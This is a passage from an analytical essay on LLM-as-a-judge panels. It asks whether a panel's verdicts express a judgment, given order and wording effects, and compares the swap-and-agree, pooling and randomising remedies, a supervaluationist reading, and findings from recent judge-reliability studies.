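An evaluator could look for one as follows. This is a proposal, not a procedure that anyone has validated. The evaluator puts several hundred pairs to the panel in both orders and under several wordings, fits the equations on some of the pairs, and holds back some presentations of the rest. There are then three ways to predict the missing verdicts:

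- **From the presentation alone.** The evaluator uses only the order and wording, for example by predicting that the first answer will win.
- **From the panel's other verdicts.** The evaluator infers one number for each pair, as Smolin and Wilder infer z, without looking at individual votes.
- **From the members' other votes.** The evaluator infers a separate number for each member on each pair, predicts how each member will vote, and applies the voting rule.

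The test needs a baseline that predicts the panel's choices from presentation alone, because that prediction would succeed for a panel that always picks the first answer. With 500 pairs, 16 presentations of each and three panel members, the test would need 24,000 votes.

One number per pair can be enough to predict the panel's verdict under every presentation, even if the members disagree. Suppose each member has a lean towards A, positive or negative, and votes for A when the lean plus a shift from the presentation is above zero. If each presentation shifts all members equally, the majority chooses A exactly when the middle member's lean plus the shift is above zero. The number needed is therefore the middle lean, which may belong to different members on different pairs.

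When a presentation shifts some members more than others, a single number may not be enough to describe its effect. In the example below, a wording that stresses sources raises Model 2's lean towards A by 2, and one that stresses clarity raises Model 3's lean by 2.

| | Model 1's lean | Model 2's lean | Model 3's lean | Plain wording | Sources wording | Clarity wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
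| Pair 1 | +1 | −1 | −3 | B | A | B |
| Pair 2 | +1 | −3 | −1 | B | B | A |

The panel's number would have to be higher for pair 1 than for pair 2 to explain the verdicts under the sources wording, and lower to explain those under the clarity wording, so no single number per pair can explain both sets of verdicts. Yet each member behaves as if it had one steady lean on each pair, and all six verdicts can be predicted from those leans and the two shifts. The members have judgments, but the panel as a whole apparently does not. Ba and colleagues' κⱼ_c measures these unequal shifts, so large values would be a warning sign.

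The possible results would then support different conclusions:

| Prediction from the panel's verdicts | Prediction from the members' votes | Conclusion it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly beats the baseline | Does no better | A judgment of the panel |
| Barely beats the baseline | Clearly beats it | Judgments of the members only |
| Barely beats the baseline | Barely beats it | Neither |

Real results would often fall between these rows. The members' votes also have an unfair advantage, because three votes contain more information than one verdict. An evaluator could reduce this advantage by repeating each presentation until further runs improve neither prediction. If the members' votes still predict much better, the panel's number leaves out something that matters.

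A result in the top row is weaker evidence for a judgment of the panel if the members are nearly identical, because one member's lean would then predict the verdicts as well as the panel's own number does, and we could explain every verdict by that member's judgment. The best evidence would come from a panel whose members often disagree, with different members in the middle on different questions, so that no single member's lean predicts the verdicts as well as the panel's number does.

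The test can also miss an inconsistency. A panel that calls an answer accurate and complete but unacceptable, as in the discursive dilemma, could pass with a middling z if its thresholds for accuracy and completeness were low and its threshold for acceptability was high, because its verdicts would be predictable even though they contradict each other. An evaluator who cares about List and Pettit's requirement has to check for logical consistency separately.

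A result in the bottom row is open to two interpretations. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish irrational systems, which violate the norms of rationality, as a person with contradictory beliefs does, from arational ones, such as toasters, to which the norms don't apply. If a panel's number predicts its verdicts well on most subjects but poorly on one, it seems fair to call the panel irrational or undecided about that subject. If the number predicts them poorly on every subject, there is no reason to think the panel had attitudes that could have been rational, and it is better described as arational.

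### What holds the judgment

A successful prediction doesn't settle whether the judgment belongs to the panel across runs, as a fixed set of models and a voting rule, or only to the panel on a particular run. Judge models often write out some reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning differs from run to run because the models sample their words at random.

Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's stated probability depends on the reasoning that precedes it. For 30 cases in each domain, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate chains of reasoning. After each chain, they asked for a probability five times. About half of the variation in a model's stated probabilities for the same case came from differences between the chains.

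This effect is substantial, but answers from different chains still have a lot in common. Suppose the stated probabilities for one case have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and half of the variance comes from the chain. The difference between two answers then has a standard deviation of about 10 points when they share a chain and 14 points when they don't. Smolin and Wilder also found that answers given after one chain helped predict decisions made after another, though usually less well than answers from the same chain. They conclude that it is sometimes useful to ascribe beliefs to a particular run as well as to the underlying model.

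If verdicts from other runs of a panel predict a run's verdict almost as well as evidence from the run itself, I think the runs are better understood as one judge considering the question on several occasions than as different judges. Each member starts a new chain of reasoning in every run, and two runs may return different winners. But people also reason differently on different days, and we don't usually count them as different people for it. If other runs predict almost nothing, there may be judgments within runs, but a developer who reports that "the panel prefers A" is attributing a preference to a panel that has no settled one.

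An evaluator could test whether the order of the two answers affects each member's reasoning or only its final choice. Each member would write one analysis of the answers, then give a verdict several times after that same analysis, with the answers listed in both orders. If the verdicts stopped flipping, order was probably acting through the reasoning, and if they kept flipping, it was affecting the choice even with the reasoning fixed. Steady verdicts would be evidence of a judgment only in that run, because an analysis that already favours one answer will tend to produce the same choice in both orders.

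A judgment may also depend on what came earlier in a conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model's traits purely by patterns in its behaviour. It reports that truthfulness stayed fairly constant through an interaction in some settings, but mirrored the model's earlier replies in others. If a judge model is strict only because the evaluator has shown it a series of strict verdicts, the strictness belongs to that conversation at least as much as to the model. A panel that starts a new conversation for each pair avoids this complication.

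A more radical proposal is to count the presentation as part of the panel. The panel shown A first would be one judge and the panel shown B first another, so a flip would be a disagreement between two judges rather than a self-contradiction. A similar approach is already normal practice in measurement. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) infer one hidden quality for each item from a judge model's ratings under four versions of a prompt. The versions differ only in typing errors, line breaks or a few synonyms, and each version has its own thresholds. But if someone restructures the prompt or rewrites whole sentences, Choi and colleagues treat the result as a new measuring instrument that needs its own checks.

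When the wording of the prompt varies, it is reasonable to treat the panel as a different judge under each prompt, for the same reason that it can be useful to divide a panel's opinions into fragments. An evaluator can use the same prompt on thousands of pairs, so the panel under that prompt has a record that we can examine. But ten prompts would then give ten judges, and dividing the panel this way doesn't tell the evaluator which one to rely on. If one number per pair predicts the verdicts under all ten prompts, there is no need to divide the panel.

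Treating the panel as a separate judge for each presentation order doesn't resolve the conflict between its answers. "The panel with A first" makes sense for one pair, but the labels A and B are arbitrary, so nothing determines which order of the next pair, C and D, belongs to the same judge. Each judge would exist for a single pair and have no record on any other. One could instead define the judges by a real difference between the items compared, so that one judge always sees the older draft first and the other always sees the newer draft first. These judges would have records across many pairs, but if the panel always picks the draft it sees first, one judge would always prefer older drafts and the other would always prefer newer ones, whatever the drafts contain.

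## What a verdict averaged over presentations expresses

Most evaluators combine the results of several presentations into one verdict, which they report as the panel's, rather than treating each order as a separate judge. Whether that verdict expresses a judgment depends on how they combine the results and on whether the panel's members respond to the answers at all.

### Three remedies for order effects

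Under *swap-and-agree*, the evaluator runs the panel with answer A first, then with answer B first in a separate conversation, and records which answer each verdict favours. If both runs favour the same answer, it wins; otherwise there is no winner. *Rehearse* (2026) describes the results by coverage (the share of pairs that receive a verdict) and selective accuracy (the share of those verdicts that are correct).

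Under *pooling*, the evaluator counts the members' votes from both orders together, so a panel of five casts ten votes. Under *randomising*, the evaluator tosses a coin to choose one order and runs the panel once.

The remedies give very different results for the panel of five judges whose majority chooses A with probability 0.942 when A comes first and 0.317 when it comes second:

| Remedy | A wins | B wins | No winner |
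|---|---|---|---|
| Swap-and-agree | 30% | 4% | 66% |
| Pooling, majority of ten votes | 64% | 14% | 21% |
| Randomising | 63% | 37% | 0% |

The swap-and-agree figures are 0.942 × 0.317 for A and 0.058 × 0.683 for B. Pooling gives A 60% of the votes on average, because each member chooses A with probability 0.8 in one order and 0.4 in the other. The 63% figure for randomising is the average of 0.942 and 0.317.

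Swap-and-agree and pooling are invariant to order by construction. Each method uses both orders and treats them alike, so it does not matter which answer the evaluator lists first when submitting the pair. Results may still vary by chance between runs, but the submitted order does not change the probability of any result.

Randomising the order of the answers removes a position's advantage only on average. Suppose every member always picks the first answer, and a developer uses the panel to compare two models on 1,000 questions. Each model will win about 500 times, with a standard deviation of about 16, so the total correctly shows no preference, even though the random order alone decides each verdict.

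Randomising the order of presentation therefore suits claims about totals better than claims about single pairs. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) had GPT-5.2 rank five models' replies to 3,000 questions. They collected five rankings per question, shuffled the replies each time, and drew their conclusions from all 15,000 rankings. Five replies can be presented in 120 orders, and the rankings of any one question cover at most five of them.

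If the coin toss counts as part of the panel, randomising the presentation satisfies the probabilistic version of framing invariance. A has a 63% chance of winning however the evaluator submits the pair, although the verdict would change about two thirds of the time if the coin had landed the other way.

### What swap-and-agree leaves out

If A is the right answer in the example, swap-and-agree is right in 88% of the cases where it names a winner, compared with 63% for randomising. It achieves this by naming a winner in only 34% of cases. *JudgeProfile* (2026) gives an idea of this coverage in practice. Its 19 judge models compared pairs of responses on 87 attributes, and the share of comparisons with a clear direction that held in both orders ranged from 27% to 64%, depending on the judge.

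Dropping the pairs without a winner can change a study's conclusions. When *JudgeProfile* left them out, judges agreed more about attributes than about which response they preferred overall. When it kept them as a third category, "no direction", the judges agreed more about overall preference (0.491) than about attributes (0.425), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, showed judges each pair of answers in both orders and recorded a tie whenever a judge's two verdicts disagreed. On LLMBar, where one answer is always better, this reduced the accuracy of all five judges he tested, by 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points. He advises against swapping the order on such benchmarks because it discards correct verdicts. But a tie always counts as an error on these benchmarks, so the rule can't correct a wrong verdict and, chance aside, could only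 lower accuracy. The drop therefore doesn't show that the remaining verdicts were worse. On MT-Bench, where human graders also declared ties, the same rule raised agreement with them by 0.7 to 4.7 points.

### Which result is the panel's opinion

A 60% share of the pooled votes is more like an opinion poll result than a judgment. It summarises how the members vote across both orders, and it can favour A even if nobody has settled the question. A majority of the pooled votes still produces a winner, though.

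A member whose answer changes when the order is swapped casts one pooled vote for each answer, and the two cancel. The pooled majority is therefore the same as the majority among members who chose the same answer in both orders. In effect, pooling applies swap-and-agree to each member separately and then counts the remaining votes.

The difference matters more as the panel grows. With 101 such judges, the pooled majority chooses A more than 99% of the time, while swap-and-agree applied to the whole panel yields no winner about 98% of the time. Both results are accurate, because the members lean slightly towards A on average, but a majority of them nearly always chooses whichever answer comes first.

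Asking what the panel thinks is ambiguous here, because a panel consists of both its members and its voting rule. Replacing a majority of five votes with a majority of ten votes pooled across both orders creates a different, order-balanced panel. That panel can arguably be said to prefer A, but the original can't, because it reverses its verdict in about two thirds of swaps. A developer who tests the order-balanced panel but runs only one order in production to save money can't assume that the production panel shares the preference.

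### The supervaluationist reading

Supervaluationism, which Kit Fine developed as a theory of vagueness in 1975, handles such cases neatly. We can acceptably draw the line between bald and not bald in many places. According to the theory, "he is bald" is true if it is true wherever we acceptably draw the line, false if it is false everywhere we do, and otherwise neither.

Applied to panels, the theory treats presentations like acceptable lines. A panel judges that A is better if and only if every admissible presentation yields A. If some presentations yield A and others don't, the panel has no determinate judgment that A is better. This condition is as demanding as strict invariance, but it can still let us ascribe a weaker judgment to a panel that fails it. A panel that returns A in one order and B in the other accepts "one of them is better" in both, so we can ascribe that judgment to it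 without saying which one it thinks is better. People are often in this position, although a panel may be in it only because the prompt didn't allow ties.

The supervaluationist reading also keeps a panel's judgments consistent. It ascribes to the panel only the verdicts accepted under every presentation, and these are consistent if the verdicts under each presentation are. Pooling verdicts across wordings doesn't guarantee consistency. Suppose an answer is acceptable exactly when it is accurate and complete, and a panel finds it accurate but incomplete under one wording, complete but inaccurate under another, and both accurate and complete under a third. The majority verdicts are then that the answer is accurate, complete and unacceptable, which is the discursive dilemma with wordings in place of voters. The supervaluationist reading avoids this contradiction by leaving all three questions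 open, but this leaves the panel's judgments incomplete, a familiar drawback of the approach.

For a noisy panel, a presentation most naturally "yields" A when A is the most likely verdict. On this reading, the panel of five has no determinate judgment, because A is more likely in one order and B in the other. Swap-and-agree still finds a winner for it 34% of the time, but only because the two runs agree by chance. A panel that returns A in 70% of runs in either order does judge that A is better, yet swap-and-agree finds no winner 42% of the time. Two runs are therefore a poor test of the supervaluationist condition. A better test runs each order many times and compares the most common verdicts.

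Much also depends on which presentations count as "admissible". A supervaluationist can exclude the one odd paraphrase in a thousand that reverses a verdict, but only for a reason independent of the reversal. Otherwise an evaluator could give a panel a determinate judgment by excluding all presentations that reverse the verdict, or remove that judgment by adding a bizarre prompt.

### Why invariance isn't enough

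The main objection to this reading is that invariance is too easy to achieve. If five judge models always pick the first answer, their verdicts always conflict when the order changes, and their ten votes across both orders always split five to five. If the evaluator records these results as ties, the panel returns "tie" under every presentation. The supervaluationist then has to say that the panel judges the two answers in every pair to be equally good, even when one is careful and the other is gibberish.

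An evaluator can avoid the worst of this by recording a clash between orders separately from a tie that the panel returns in each order. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) also sorts split votes by their cause. A judge sees each pair in both orders under two prompts, which gives four votes. In one kind of two–two split, the judge picks the same slot every time, while in another it picks the first slot under one prompt and the second slot under the other. If order had no effect, these two kinds would be equally common on average, but a Qwen judge with random sampling turned off produced 909 splits of the first kind and 19 of the second. Recording them all as ties would have hidden the slot preference that caused nearly all of them.

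Better record-keeping doesn't remove the objection, because other empty rules are invariant too. A panel could always prefer the answer whose text comes first alphabetically. Its verdict would stay the same when the answers swapped places, would hardly ever be a tie, and could even change when someone edited an opening word. So to count as a judgment, a verdict must also tend to change when the edits bear on which answer is better, and mostly stay the same otherwise. To test this, an evaluator can insert a serious error into the favoured answer and check that the panel's support for that answer falls in both orders.

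Real judges can be stable without being very responsive. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama 3 8B scored each response three times with an exact consistency of 97.3%, but its mathematics scores had a correlation of only 0.026 with human ratings. Other judges respond strongly to formatting, which matters little. Soumik gave judges the same content in plain prose and in Markdown. Even after he averaged over both orders, four of the five judges clearly favoured the Markdown version. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73 to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators.

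Swapping the answers' positions can't remove a preference for formatting, because the formatting moves with the answer. A panel of judges with this preference probably still makes judgments, though by a poor standard, since its verdicts depend predictably on features of the answers. Requiring the panel to respond to quality in every respect would replace the question of whether it judges with whether it judges well.

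Invariance by construction also does not guarantee a large gain in accuracy. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested typed decision models as possible replacements for language models as judges. All of them had a position bias. Averaging their probabilities over both orders removed it but changed accuracy by only −0.2 to +3.8 percentage points. The same paper found no position bias in the 2026 language models it tested as judges, so balancing the order may matter less for the newest panels.

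### How balancing weakens a preference

Balancing can hide a real preference as well as a spurious one. Awuni and colleagues reported this when they tested whether judges favour answers from their own model family. They ran every pair in both orders and gave each answer half a point when the winner changed with the order. This prevents slot-following from favouring either answer, but it also erases any family preference the judge had on those pairs.

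By this method, judges gave their own family 6.7 percentage points more support than they gave other families. On stable pairs, where the same answer won in both orders, the difference was 21.1 points. Awuni and colleagues warn that the larger figure isn't a corrected estimate, because choosing pairs by their outcome changes both which pairs are counted and the mix of judges. Qwen, for instance, contributes far more stable pairs than Gemma.

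The panel of five shows how both distortions arise. Each member chooses A with probability 0.8 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, which correspond to odds of 4 to 1 and 2 to 3. Both would result if the content favoured A by 1.63 to 1 and first place multiplied an answer's odds by 2.45. Without any order effect, each member would choose A 62% of the time, close to A's 60% share of the pooled votes. But if first place multiplied the odds by 10, A's share would fall to 54%, even though the content favoured A just as much.

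Counting only members who choose the same answer in both orders exaggerates the preference instead. Of these, 73% choose A under either position effect. Their odds of choosing A are 2.67 to 1, the square of 1.63, because the position effect cancels across the two orders and the lean toward A counts twice. An evaluator could recover the lean in this simple model by taking the square root, but the correction would be only approximate with real data, where the lean and the position effect vary between pairs. A share of pooled votes is a poor measure of how strongly a panel prefers an answer, and it is unsuitable for comparing panels with different position biases.

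### Whether the invariance belongs to the panel

A critic may object that an order-balanced panel has no settled view, because its invariance comes from its designer. The members still change their votes when the order changes, and the designer has arranged for those changes to cancel out.

Human committees also owe much of their consistency to procedure. A hiring committee may read applications in random order, remove the names and score candidates before discussing them, because irrelevant details would otherwise sway its members. We still attribute the choice to the committee rather than to whoever wrote the rules. Organisers of citizens' assemblies often select the members by procedure too, using a lottery with demographic quotas like the one Sana and colleagues adapt for choosing whose preferences to train on. This design makes the assembly representative, but the recommendations are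 still the assembly's.

The comparison is imperfect because committee members usually know their rules and can complain about them or ask to change them, while judge models that answer separately can't. This difference would matter a great deal if the question were whether the panel is an agent that governs itself. It matters less for the weaker notion of judgment, since a jury can find a defendant guilty even though jurors rarely design their own procedures and may not understand the reasons for them.

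The procedure's contribution to a verdict seems more important than who wrote it. Swap-and-agree names a winner only when the members' votes produce that winner in both orders, and otherwise withholds a verdict. When the members vote purely by slot, the result comes entirely from the procedure and would be the same whatever the answers contained. When they vote mostly on content, the procedure removes an occasional mistake. An evaluator can show which case is closer by reporting how often the two orders disagreed before they were combined. In Soumik's study, Claude Sonnet 4 with swapping returned a tie 32.8% of the time, but only 12.5% when the prompt also asked for rubric scores and step-by-step reasoning. The rule for combining the orders was the same, so the extra stability came from the judge's response to a better prompt.

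The designer decides how readily a panel withholds a verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied panels of three that checked claims against evidence and could report that the evidence conflicted. On one dataset, the majority wrongly took a side in 27 cases of conflicting evidence. In 13 of them it outvoted a member who hadn't taken a side, and in the other 14 all three members made the same mistake. A rule that took a side only when no member reported a conflict caught 89.3% of the conflicting cases but was right on only 67.0% of the clear ones, compared with 78.0% for direct judging. Which rule is right depends on whether a missed conflict is worse than a missed answer, and no fact about the members settles that.

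### Orders can be listed but wordings can't

Checking every order is easy for two answers but impractical for ten, which have more than 3.6 million orders. For rubrics that list five possible scores, *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) uses ten of the 120 orders, chosen so that each score appears twice in every position. This cancels any bias that depends only on position, but not bias that depends on which scores are next to each other.

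Exact balance mattered little. In 10 of 12 comparisons, Xu and colleagues found no clear difference in agreement with human ratings between the ten balanced orders and ten random ones. For the judges that improved, using three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement from using ten.

No complete list of possible wordings exists, so an evaluator can only sample them. If a panel returns A under all 20 wordings drawn at random from a pool, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of the wordings in the pool would give another verdict. With five wordings the limit is 45%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300 wordings. These figures assume a defined pool to draw from. In practice, somebody writes a few prompts, which probably resemble one another more than they resemble the prompts other people would write.

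The sampled wordings also may not all ask the same question. *JudgeSense* uses five templates for each of its four tasks and checks automatically that paired templates request the same labels and that none asks the reverse question. An earlier version, since withdrawn, contained a reversed template that made judges look less consistent than they were. But the checks can't establish that "factually correct" and "accurate" set the same standard for a given judge, and *JudgeSense* describes this equivalence as an assumption. If it is false, a panel might change its verdict between wordings because it correctly interpreted two different questions.

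*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* recommends keeping one request format, because moving the same text into another format changed 4.5 to 5.5% of the median model's verdicts. A fixed format makes results comparable, but it provides no evidence about what verdicts the panel would return in any other format.
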